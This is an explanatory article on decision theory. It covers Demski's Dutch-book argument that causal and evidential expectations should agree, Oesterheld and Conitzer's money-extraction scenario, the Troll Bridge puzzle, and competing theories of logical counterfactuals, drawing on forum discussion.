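CDT doesn't have to change what the agent believes while it acts, because it is a rule for choosing and not for believing. But the sale is part of the choice, so CDT must compare "a and sell" with "a and keep" as it compares any other options, by supposing that the agent brings a about.

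Demski saw the bets as a way to make precise an argument for EDT by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano argued that someone who must pick L or R will face either the outcomes they expect given that they pick L or those they expect given R. They never expect to face the outcomes of an intervention, so it is hard to see why those should matter.

### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that P(a) is above 0. If P(a) is 0, the bet is worth nothing beforehand and edt(a) is 0/0. The possible loss also shrinks with P(a). At P(a) = 0.01, the same bet is worth only 0.06. Under a strict Dutch-book argument, any sure loss is irrational, but Demski noted that a theory of limited reasoners might be more lenient. Logical induction, a MIRI method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, requires only that a bookie with limited computing power can't take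 unlimited money. By that standard, an agent could keep a large gap for a rare action, and keep it for longer. Demski had often used epsilon-exploration to justify assuming that P(a) is above 0, but by 2020 he was less fond of it. He suggested the chicken rule, or a principle that agents should feel free to take any of their options.

The argument also requires that the bets not change the agent's behaviour. A commenter objected that buying the bet might change which action the agent then takes, in which case the argument would limit the gap between the two expectations but not eliminate it. The bet's design partly answers this, because a bet that looks worthless during the decision gives a CDT agent no reason to favour or avoid action a. Demski also proposed shrinking the stakes, say to a thousandth, so that they matter less than everything else in the decision, but this fails if two actions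 are exactly tied. The agent's counterfactuals about the bet must also be reasonable, because an agent that thinks buying it would cause a disaster will refuse. Demski pointed out that people routinely apply Dutch-book arguments to events they can influence, such as an election they can vote in. He conceded that this wasn't fully convincing and that different laws of probability might hold for our own actions, though he didn't know what those laws would be.

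The bookie needs to know only P(a), edt(a) and cdt(a), all of which the agent knows. It doesn't need to predict the agent's choice, because the agent sells under every option. A bookie with inside information could take money from any agent, so a loss to one would prove nothing about the agent's counterfactuals.

One possible defense of the agent is that, between the two offers, it learns which action it is about to take. Demski replied that the agent makes no new observation, and that considering an action isn't the same as knowing you will take it. Even if the agent did learn something, it would sell regardless of what it learned. A person may reasonably buy a bet that some piece of news would make them regret, but shouldn't buy one they are certain to regret whatever the news is.

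### Agents that explore, and agents that know

Alex Mennen challenged the first assumption by asking where the probability of action a comes from. Suppose it comes from epsilon-exploration, where the agent chooses only its top action but a random process sometimes makes it take a different one. If a isn't the top action, the agent will choose "b and sell", where b is some other action, and the bet is void. If exploration makes the agent take action a without selling, it still holds the bet and collects on it.

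If exploration accounts for the whole 0.2 in the numbers above, the agent loses 0.5 in 80 percent of cases and gains 5 on average in the other 20 percent, for an expected profit of 0.6. Mennen added that if the agent could decide about the sale even while exploring, it would keep the bet, because cdt(a) describes what happens when it intends to take a, and here it intended something else. The argument also fails if the agent is unsure only because it expects to learn something before acting, since its expectations will have changed by then. It has no particular reason to sell a bet written in terms of its old expectations, and no reason to buy one written in terms of the new ones.

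Demski agreed that such an explorer isn't Dutch-booked, but replied that "CDT recommends a dutch book." He distinguished between a decision theory as a norm and as an algorithm. At MIRI, people tended to treat CDT or EDT as the program an agent runs. Academic philosophers usually treat a decision theory as a standard for what an agent ought to do, whether or not any agent could compute it. A standard has to apply to every agent, including those that explore at random or don't know what they will do. CDT's defenders also rely on this when they use the smoking lesion, since an agent that followed either theory could hardly end up in that situation.

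With this reply, the objection is no longer that the agent loses money but that it gets bad advice. Whether the advice is bad depends on what counts as an action. If a includes random slips, selling a bet worth 6 for 0.5 is terrible advice. If a includes only what the agent intends, Mennen's explorer is right to treat the two cases differently. Another commenter proposed repairing CDT along these lines, by counting only the decision procedure's output as the action and treating a seizure that moves the agent's hand as part of the environment.

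Demski had a further reason to think that such gaps wouldn't last. If an agent looks far enough ahead and knows that no action will trap it, a large disagreement between edt(a) and cdt(a) is worth investigating by taking a. The action then stays rare only if the two expectations converge. An agent that is shortsighted or afraid of traps may never investigate, and its expectations may differ forever.

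The argument places almost no constraint on an agent that works out exactly what it will do. It requires edt(a) = cdt(a) only for the action the agent takes, because no other action has positive probability. In other words, supposing something true should change nothing. A defender of physical causation can accept this in Newcomb's problem, where CDT and EDT agree on the value of taking both boxes and disagree only about taking one. Death in Damascus is harder, because the usual CDT agent gives itself an even chance of escaping death in a city where it will certainly die.

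Demski also tried to extend the bets to actions of probability zero, using a version of EDT that supplies a value where the ordinary formula gives 0/0. The bookie would pay the agent to accept a bet on such an action, a, then charge it to cancel. This isn't a Dutch book, because an agent that never takes a can keep the bookie's money. But CDT would rank "a and pay to cancel" above plain a, which Demski thought was moderately damning.

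### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, aim at a narrower target, CDT in its usual sense, which takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Their first scenario has a seller with two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy, and her predictions are right with probability 0.75. Whichever box he buys, it holds the money with probability only 0.25, so he expects to lose 25 cents:

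0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

EDT therefore recommends buying nothing. CDT treats the contents as fixed. The seller can't have predicted that the buyer would buy both boxes, so at least one is full. The buyer's probabilities that each box is full must then add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is ½ or more. Under CDT, that box has an expected value of at least $1.50, which would be a profit of at least 50 cents, so he buys it.

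That is only an expected loss. To make it certain, they have the seller offer on Monday, after the prediction but before Tuesday's sale, to cancel the sale for 20 cents. On Monday the buyer treats the purchase like any other future event and expects it to cost him 25 cents. He therefore pays the 20 cents, though he could have refused both offers and paid nothing.

Demski's bookie exploits the same habit of valuing a choice differently at the moment of choosing, but his argument needs no predictor and applies to any kind of counterfactual. Oesterheld and Conitzer need a seller who can predict the choice, though she only has to do better than chance if she adjusts the prize. They conclude that CDT needs substantial change, and that it should perhaps stop recommending taking both boxes. Demski's argument doesn't support taking one box in general, because an EDT agent that knows its own policy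 can also end up taking both.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz replied in *More troublesome sequential choices* that a better version of CDT uses the agent's beliefs at the end of deliberation. Under this version, a buyer about to take one box would think it was empty and prefer the other, so he can't settle on either box. He also can't settle on buying nothing, because both boxes would then probably be full. He should stay undecided. If the predictor can't foresee how the indecision ends, the buyer makes a profit on average and does better than someone following EDT.

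This is close to the ratifiability rule with mixed strategies and has the same weakness. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a seller who leaves both boxes empty if she predicts that the buyer will randomise, and then no option is stable. Schwarz allowed that if the predictor can foresee how the indecision ends, the rules of rational choice may give no answer. He thought it could then be sensible to pay the 20 cents as protection against one's own later foolishness.

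### How much a sure loss proves

When Demski published his first version, he wondered how special a status Dutch-book arguments should have. Those that spread the bets over time are especially open to doubt. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* points out that one of them supports the Reflection Principle (roughly, that people should already hold the opinions they expect to hold later), even though the principle has many convincing counterexamples.

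EDT also has conflicts between earlier and later choices, so a defender of CDT may ask why this one matters. Demski's answer applies to problems where the payoff depends only on the actions the agent actually takes, not on what it would have done elsewhere. If the possible histories in such a problem are drawn as a tree, a choice at one branch affects only what happens further along that branch. The earlier agent counts each option at the value EDT will later give it, multiplied by the probability of reaching that branch, so the earlier and later agents rank the options the same way. Newcomb's problem meets the condition on payoffs, but XOR blackmail doesn't.

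More recent work makes it harder to draw a general lesson in EDT's favour. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a case with successive choices where EDT predictably does worse than CDT. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) finds that, under the assumptions behind these charges of inconsistency, any theory that satisfies two attractive postulates faces a similar charge. Rothfus (2022), in *A plan-based causal decision theory*, offers a form of CDT that values present and future acts consistently in a related problem.

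Demski claimed only that cdt(a) and edt(a) should be equal for actions the agent might take. An agent can meet that requirement without computing its counterfactuals from conditional probabilities. CDT can also assign values where conditional probabilities are undefined. Demski thought the Troll Bridge puzzle was a strong reason to prefer a CDT agent whose two expectations agree to an agent that uses EDT directly. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), he again concluded that the expectations should be equal.

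He called this "almost the most boring possible answer" to how counterfactuals work, because it leaves the hard decision problems to some other part of the theory. It also creates a problem for theories built to take one box. Timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of functional decision theory, counts as CDT in the broad sense. If a Newcomb predictor is good but knows less than the agent about what the agent will choose, timeless decision theory must either take both boxes or be open to the Dutch book.

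## Are counterfactuals invented by the agent, and what constrains them?

If counterfactual expectations should equal conditional ones, an agent could apparently drop counterfactuals and follow evidential decision theory (EDT). Demski hesitated to draw this conclusion because of a puzzle he described in *Troll Bridge* (2019). He credited the results to his colleague Sam Eisenstat.

An agent wants to get past a bridge. Crossing it is worth +10, and a worse route through the stream is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge with the agent on it, for −10, if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". In the first version, the dumb reason is unsound logic. The agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. (An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so an agent that relied on one could "prove" that any action was best.)

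The agent looks for proofs of the form "if I take this action, I get this much" and takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. In a tie, it stays off the bridge. This design avoids the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, but it fails here:

1. Suppose that PA proves "if I cross, I get −10", and that the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent crosses only if it has also proved that crossing pays some better amount. Crossing can't pay two different amounts, so PA proves that the agent doesn't cross.
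3. PA then proves "if I cross, I get 10" as well, because the "if" clause is false. PA can verify that this proof exists and that the agent crosses when it finds one. So PA also proves that the agent crosses, and is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. Hence a proof of "if I cross, I get −10" would make that sentence true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves it.

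The agent finds this proof, also proves that staying off the bridge gives a utility of 0, and doesn't cross. Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up, as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He doesn't object to the choice itself, because a consistent PA can't prove its own consistency, so an agent that acts only on proofs can't establish that the bridge is safe.

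The same strange reasoning leads an agent that uses probabilities to a bad choice. This agent gives probability 1 to whatever its logic proves and takes the action with the highest expected utility. It also follows the chicken rule, crossing if it ever gives crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule. If the agent had a proof that crossing yields a utility of −10, it would prefer to stay, so it could cross only because of the chicken rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. Again, a proof of the sentence would make it true, so by Löb's theorem there is a proof. The agent refuses to cross even if the explosion would lower its utility by only 0.000001, because it is certain that crossing would lead to an explosion.

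The chicken rule was supposed to prevent this kind of error, and without it the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem return. Replacing it with random exploration doesn't help, since a troll can also count exploring as a dumb reason to cross.

### Is refusing to cross a mistake?

A commenter on *Troll Bridge* thought the first agent's reasoning was sane. The commenter argued that the agent would cross only if it had proved that crossing was a good idea, which would mean it had also proved its own logic consistent. Only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so the agent should not cross.

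Demski answered with an example from chess. A player sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She reasons that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so she doesn't try it. Demski argued that she should work out where the move leads before concluding anything from it about her own skill. When questioned, he conceded that it can make sense to expect more bad moves after one that looks bad, but he still thought it made no sense if the move looked bad only because she expected mistakes to follow it.

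He also conceded that the agent that acts only on proofs might be reasoning sanely, since it would never take a risk anyway. But an agent that uses probabilities can take a calculated risk and has no independent reason to think that crossing is dumb, so Demski called its reasoning circular. The objection seems fairer against this second agent. Another commenter suggested that the agent's counterfactuals are right for an outside observer but not for the agent itself. An observer who knows the agent's source code and sees it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, but the agent shouldn't use that inference while it is deciding.

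The scope of the argument is less clear. One reader expected that an agent confident, but not certain, of its own consistency would cross. Demski replied that an uncertain agent would still accept a proof, and would become certain once it found this one. He said that an exploring agent based on logical induction could cross safely many times, collecting +10 each time, and then find the proof and stop, but he didn't give the derivation for that case. The reader pointed out that an agent with limited time might cross before finding the proof, which undermines the step from "there is a proof" to "the agent believes it". Demski thought that a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proof searches would fill the gap, given some further assumptions.

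Logical induction works like a market in which simple programs, called traders, bet on mathematical sentences, and the prices serve as the agent's probabilities. Traders can profit without risk by buying a proved sentence, so they drive its price up to 1. One variant limits how many bets a trader can make, so the agent might still disbelieve that the bridge will explode even if it saw a proof. The argument from Löb's theorem requires that such a proof would convince the agent. If it wouldn't, no such proof exists and the agent crosses.

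In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski found this interesting but unprincipled. Tying beliefs more tightly to logic generally improves them, and only the bridge gives the agent a reason to limit this. He wanted a solution for agents that fully accept every proof they find. He also set aside agents that learn by trial and error without reasoning logically. A troll that punishes exploration can keep some of them off the bridge, but an agent that starts optimistic will cross and keep crossing. In Troll Bridge itself, the agent refuses to cross regardless of its prior beliefs.

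### Rules that don't pick out one answer

Eisenstat presented Troll Bridge as an argument for CDT in Demski's broad sense. Demski long resisted the argument because he couldn't see how anyone would determine which counterfactuals were correct. He gradually realised that Eisenstat didn't think anyone needed to determine this.

Demski explains the subjective theory of counterfactuals by comparing it with probability. The axioms of probability require, for instance, that P(not A) = 1 − P(A), but they don't determine how likely rain is tomorrow. Anyone who insisted on finding the objectively correct belief for every situation would have had trouble discovering those axioms. On this theory, people have made the same mistake about what would happen if an agent acted differently. They should first allow a very broad range of answers, then look for the few rules that separate rational counterfactual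 beliefs from irrational ones.

The permissive theory has almost no such rules. Write C(A|B) for "if B were the case, A would be". The theory's basic axiom is:

C(A|B) and B together imply A

If the agent thinks that crossing would get it 10 and then crosses, it must get 10 or give up the belief. It can test its beliefs about any action by taking that action. Any further axioms must be weak enough to allow taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The agent experiments only when it thinks that what it would learn is worth what it might lose, rather than following a chicken rule or exploring at random.

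A permissive agent can cross the bridge, because its counterfactual expectation for crossing could remain at 10 even if it proved "if I cross, I get −10" in the logician's sense. Demski still rejects the permissive theory, mainly because it lets counterfactual and conditional expectations differ, which exposes the agent to his Dutch book. Eisenstat had favoured something like it but came to accept Demski's argument.

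The inferential theory, which Demski regards as the intuition behind EDT, is at the other extreme. To evaluate an action, the agent adds it to what it knows and sees what follows. A Bayesian agent updates on the action as if it had observed it, while an agent that works by proof adds it as an axiom. This keeps the two expectations equal, but it leads the agent to refuse to cross at Troll Bridge. If the agent has proved that crossing leads to an explosion, the explosion follows once it supposes that it crosses.

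### Matching conditionals without being computed from them

Demski's own proposal, the restrictive theory, lies between these. In this theory, an agent's counterfactual expectations should match its conditional expectations in the situations it really faces, but the agent shouldn't calculate one from the other. The two can then differ in a situation the agent only supposes, such as the one in the Troll Bridge proof.

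Suppose an agent's conditional and counterfactual expectations are both 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. Because the two agree, nobody can Dutch-book the agent. Now suppose, as the proof does, that the agent has proved that crossing pays −10. Its conditional expectation for crossing falls to −10, but its counterfactual expectation can stay at 10. The agent acts on the counterfactual expectation, so within the supposition it still crosses. It does so because it expects crossing to go well, so the troll has no reason to blow up the bridge. The step from "there is a proof that crossing is bad" to "crossing is bad" therefore fails, and Löb's theorem can't be applied. Since the agent never finds such a proof, its conditional expectation actually stays at 10, equal to its counterfactual one.

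A troll could punish any agent whose two expectations differ. Demski thinks this would spoil the puzzle, because the troll would then blow up any agent that doesn't decide as EDT does, and EDT doesn't cross. No agent could get the 10 for crossing, so refusing to cross would no longer look foolish.

A commenter on *Troll Bridge* worried about building an agent that could ignore conclusive evidence against its own counterfactuals. Demski accepted this as "precisely the sacrifice" he was making. He thought such a counterfactual might be "wrong in logic" but wouldn't be wrong about anything that happens, and that an agent that has safely crossed many similar bridges has good grounds for the counterfactual. He added that some sacrifice of this kind is unavoidable, because any agent whose expectations fully respect logical entailment will fail at Troll Bridge.

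This leaves the question of why the two expectations should ever agree, if no rule forces them to. Demski's answer is that the agent should learn the agreement from experience, and he uses Newcomb's problem to show why the permissive theory doesn't guarantee it. The agent plays repeatedly. The small box holds 1, and the big box holds 10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only that box. Let p be the agent's probability that it will take one box. It considers two hypotheses about its payoffs:

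physical: one box pays 10p, both boxes pay 1 + 10p

logical: one box pays 10, both boxes pay 1

If the agent is sure what it will do, the hypotheses give the same value for that action and differ only on the other action. If the agent gives each action probability ½, then under the physical hypothesis taking one box has an expected value of 5 and taking both has an expected value of 6. If the agent then takes one box and gets 10, the logical hypothesis was right, so traders who bet on it should profit.

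But the permissive agent also has a belief about what taking both boxes would have paid, and traders bet on that too. If the physical hypothesis dominates the market, learning that the big box was full raises the market's estimate from 6 to 11. Traders who had backed the logical hypothesis's value of 1 lose their money, and the agent never observes anything that would correct the estimate. It may therefore keep believing the physical hypothesis indefinitely, even though the logical one correctly predicts every payoff it receives.

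Demski didn't prove that this must happen. He had tried to show that the physical hypothesis would lose, but failed. A commenter argued that the price for the untaken action might not move, in which case the logical hypothesis would win. Demski said that would be great if true.

Eisenstat at one point defended the permissive agent. The agent might believe that the predictor fills the box only when the agent takes one box as an experiment, and that the box would be empty if it took one box for the money. No experiment could refute this. Demski accepted that such an agent can't learn, but didn't think this justified a rule that favours the physical hypothesis forever. The same rule could stop an agent from learning the value of the $10 bill by taking it.

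With ordinary conditional bets, by contrast, a bet on what happens if the agent takes both boxes is refunded when it takes one. The logical hypothesis would then profit from the actions the agent takes without losing money on the others. A restrictive agent should learn this way, so it would come to value taking one box at 10 and taking both at 1, and would take one.

### What Demski had not constructed

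All this describes how a restrictive agent ought to behave, but Demski had no formal system that behaves that way. He saw two main ways to get one. One is to add enough axioms to the permissive theory that the agent must learn the logical hypothesis, but not so many that it fails at Troll Bridge.

The other is to keep conditional bets but make them insensitive to proofs. Under the usual formula for conditional probability, a proof that B implies A forces the probability of A given B to 1. Demski would have to abandon that formula even when P(B) is above zero, which he called a radical step. In the comments he sketched a contract that ties a bet on "A and B" to a hedge against B being false, so that traders can't buy or sell either part separately. If the agent never takes action B, a trader gains nothing by correcting the price to fit the proof. Demski admitted that this "sounds like a huge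 hack".

He also wanted a proof that the two expectations converge, at least when the agent gets good feedback and has no reason to fear irreversible mistakes. He hoped to show that a restrictive agent would have less reason than a permissive one to rewrite itself. XOR blackmail and other problems that call for updateless reasoning would still need a separate theory.

One commenter doubted that only formal details were missing. If the agent does its counterfactual reasoning in some system X, a troll can blow up the bridge when X is inconsistent, and the original argument still works with X in place of PA. Demski replied that the argument works only if X resembles ordinary logic, and that he planned to make X very weak. But he agreed that the worry was serious, because an agent that learned its counterfactuals might come to trust something like PA internally and become vulnerable again.

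The commenter also argued that if nobody can find the bad inference in Troll Bridge, a system that learns to make good inferences should learn to refuse to cross. Demski's candidate for the bad inference was the step from "crossing and getting 10 won't both happen" to "if I crossed, I wouldn't get 10". This diagnosis is reasonable, but rejecting one inference doesn't determine which others the agent should keep. So far, the restrictive theory shows that an agent could consistently cross, but not how it would come to have the right expectations.

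### Other ways to do without correct counterfactuals

Jessica Taylor, in *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* (2020), doubted that a theory of logically impossible worlds could succeed, because reasoning about them eventually runs into contradictions. One of her alternatives is counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened. The agent is uncertain which action it will take, believes it controls the choice, and works out what follows from each possibility. In her other alternative, the agent's source code varies with its action, so each option corresponds to a different, consistent program.

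Demski shares the nonrealist view that there are no correct counterfactuals to discover. But he thought nonrealism also included the inferential theory, which starts from a different intuition and fails at Troll Bridge. A commenter on *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* concedes much of this, saying that a nonrealist approach probably has to make the agent play chicken to keep it uncertain of its action, and that Troll Bridge is a problem for approaches that do so.

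In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019), Chris Leong proposed that agents construct counterfactuals by forgetting. A complete description of an agent and its surroundings allows only one action. To get a real choice, we must erase enough information about the agent that several consistent worlds fit what remains.

Leong's main example is a version of Newcomb's problem with a transparent big box. A perfect predictor puts $1,000,000 in it only if the agent will take just that box on seeing the money. An agent that sees the money will therefore always take one box, so asking what it should do is trivial. If we erase both the agent's decision and what it sees, two kinds of agent are possible. One sees the money, takes just the big box and gets $1,000,000. The other sees an empty big box, takes both boxes and gets $1,000, so taking one box is better.

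In the five-and-ten problem, the agent forgets everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability, then compares the possible probabilities without needing to explore. Leong regards playing chicken as a trick that lets an agent act as if it had forgotten.

Erasing too much can leave the agent unable to evaluate its options. Suppose that taking one box leads to a later choice between $1,000 and $2,000, while taking both leads to a choice between nothing and $10 million. If the agent forgets that it maximises utility, it can't tell what it would choose later, so neither first choice has a definite value. Leong proposes comparing whole policies that cover all the choices. The proposal is still informal and has no general rule for what to erase. It also starts from a causal model in which somebody has already identified the agent, although finding the boundary between agent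 and environment from the inside was a large part of the original problem.

In *The Nature of Counterfactuals* (2021), Leong described counterfactuals as tools that people construct, though evolution has shaped how we construct them to fit reality. Leong went on to argue that counterfactuals are circular because we can understand them only by reasoning counterfactually, and offered a $1,000 prize for the best post on the idea. Several people replied that causal diagrams explain counterfactuals without circularity. Leong answered that the diagrams rely on CDT's treatment of actions, which gives the wrong answer in Newcomb's problem.

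The prize went to the writer tailcalled for *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"* (2022), which argues that we make up counterfactuals but not causality. Evolution produces many organisms with slightly different DNA, and what happens to them depends on real causes. This resembles Demski's appeal to experience, except that the variation comes from a population rather than one agent's experiments.

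In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski reports a different reservation from Garrabrant, who would say that probability suits things that neither affect the agent nor are affected by it, so the consequences of actions need another concept. In defence, Demski argued that suitably generalised probabilistic reasoning already achieves a great deal.

A researcher working on infra-Bayesianism questioned whether the theory needed to "respect logic". In infra-Bayesianism, an agent's hypotheses describe the world only in part. If the world fits one of them, the agent should eventually do at least as well as that hypothesis implies it can. The researcher asked for a case where such an agent would fail because it didn't respect logic. Demski didn't have one, and thought these agents might well handle Troll Bridge by discarding hypotheses that kept them off the bridge. He objected that this wouldn't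 reveal what the correct reasoning was. The researcher also asked why an agent should care about bets that nobody in its environment can offer. Demski agreed this was a weakness, but said that Dutch-book arguments had often led to properties that were attractive for other reasons.

### After 2021

Demski continued to defend the restrictive theory in replies to readers of the 2021 post, but those replies don't include the missing construction. Under the post itself, one reader asked whether anyone had seriously attempted the mathematics, and another asked about its status. Neither question was answered there. A third reader offered a theory of logical counterfactuals that was meant to let an agent avoid the Dutch book and cross the bridge. The reader said that the theory wasn't fully formalised, had no theory of learning, and would have the agent take one box or two depending on how one set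 up Newcomb's problem.

The forum's index of posts on *Counterfactuals* lists work up to April 2025, and none of the titles refers to a completed restrictive theory. This is weak evidence that no such theory exists, because someone may have developed the idea under another name.
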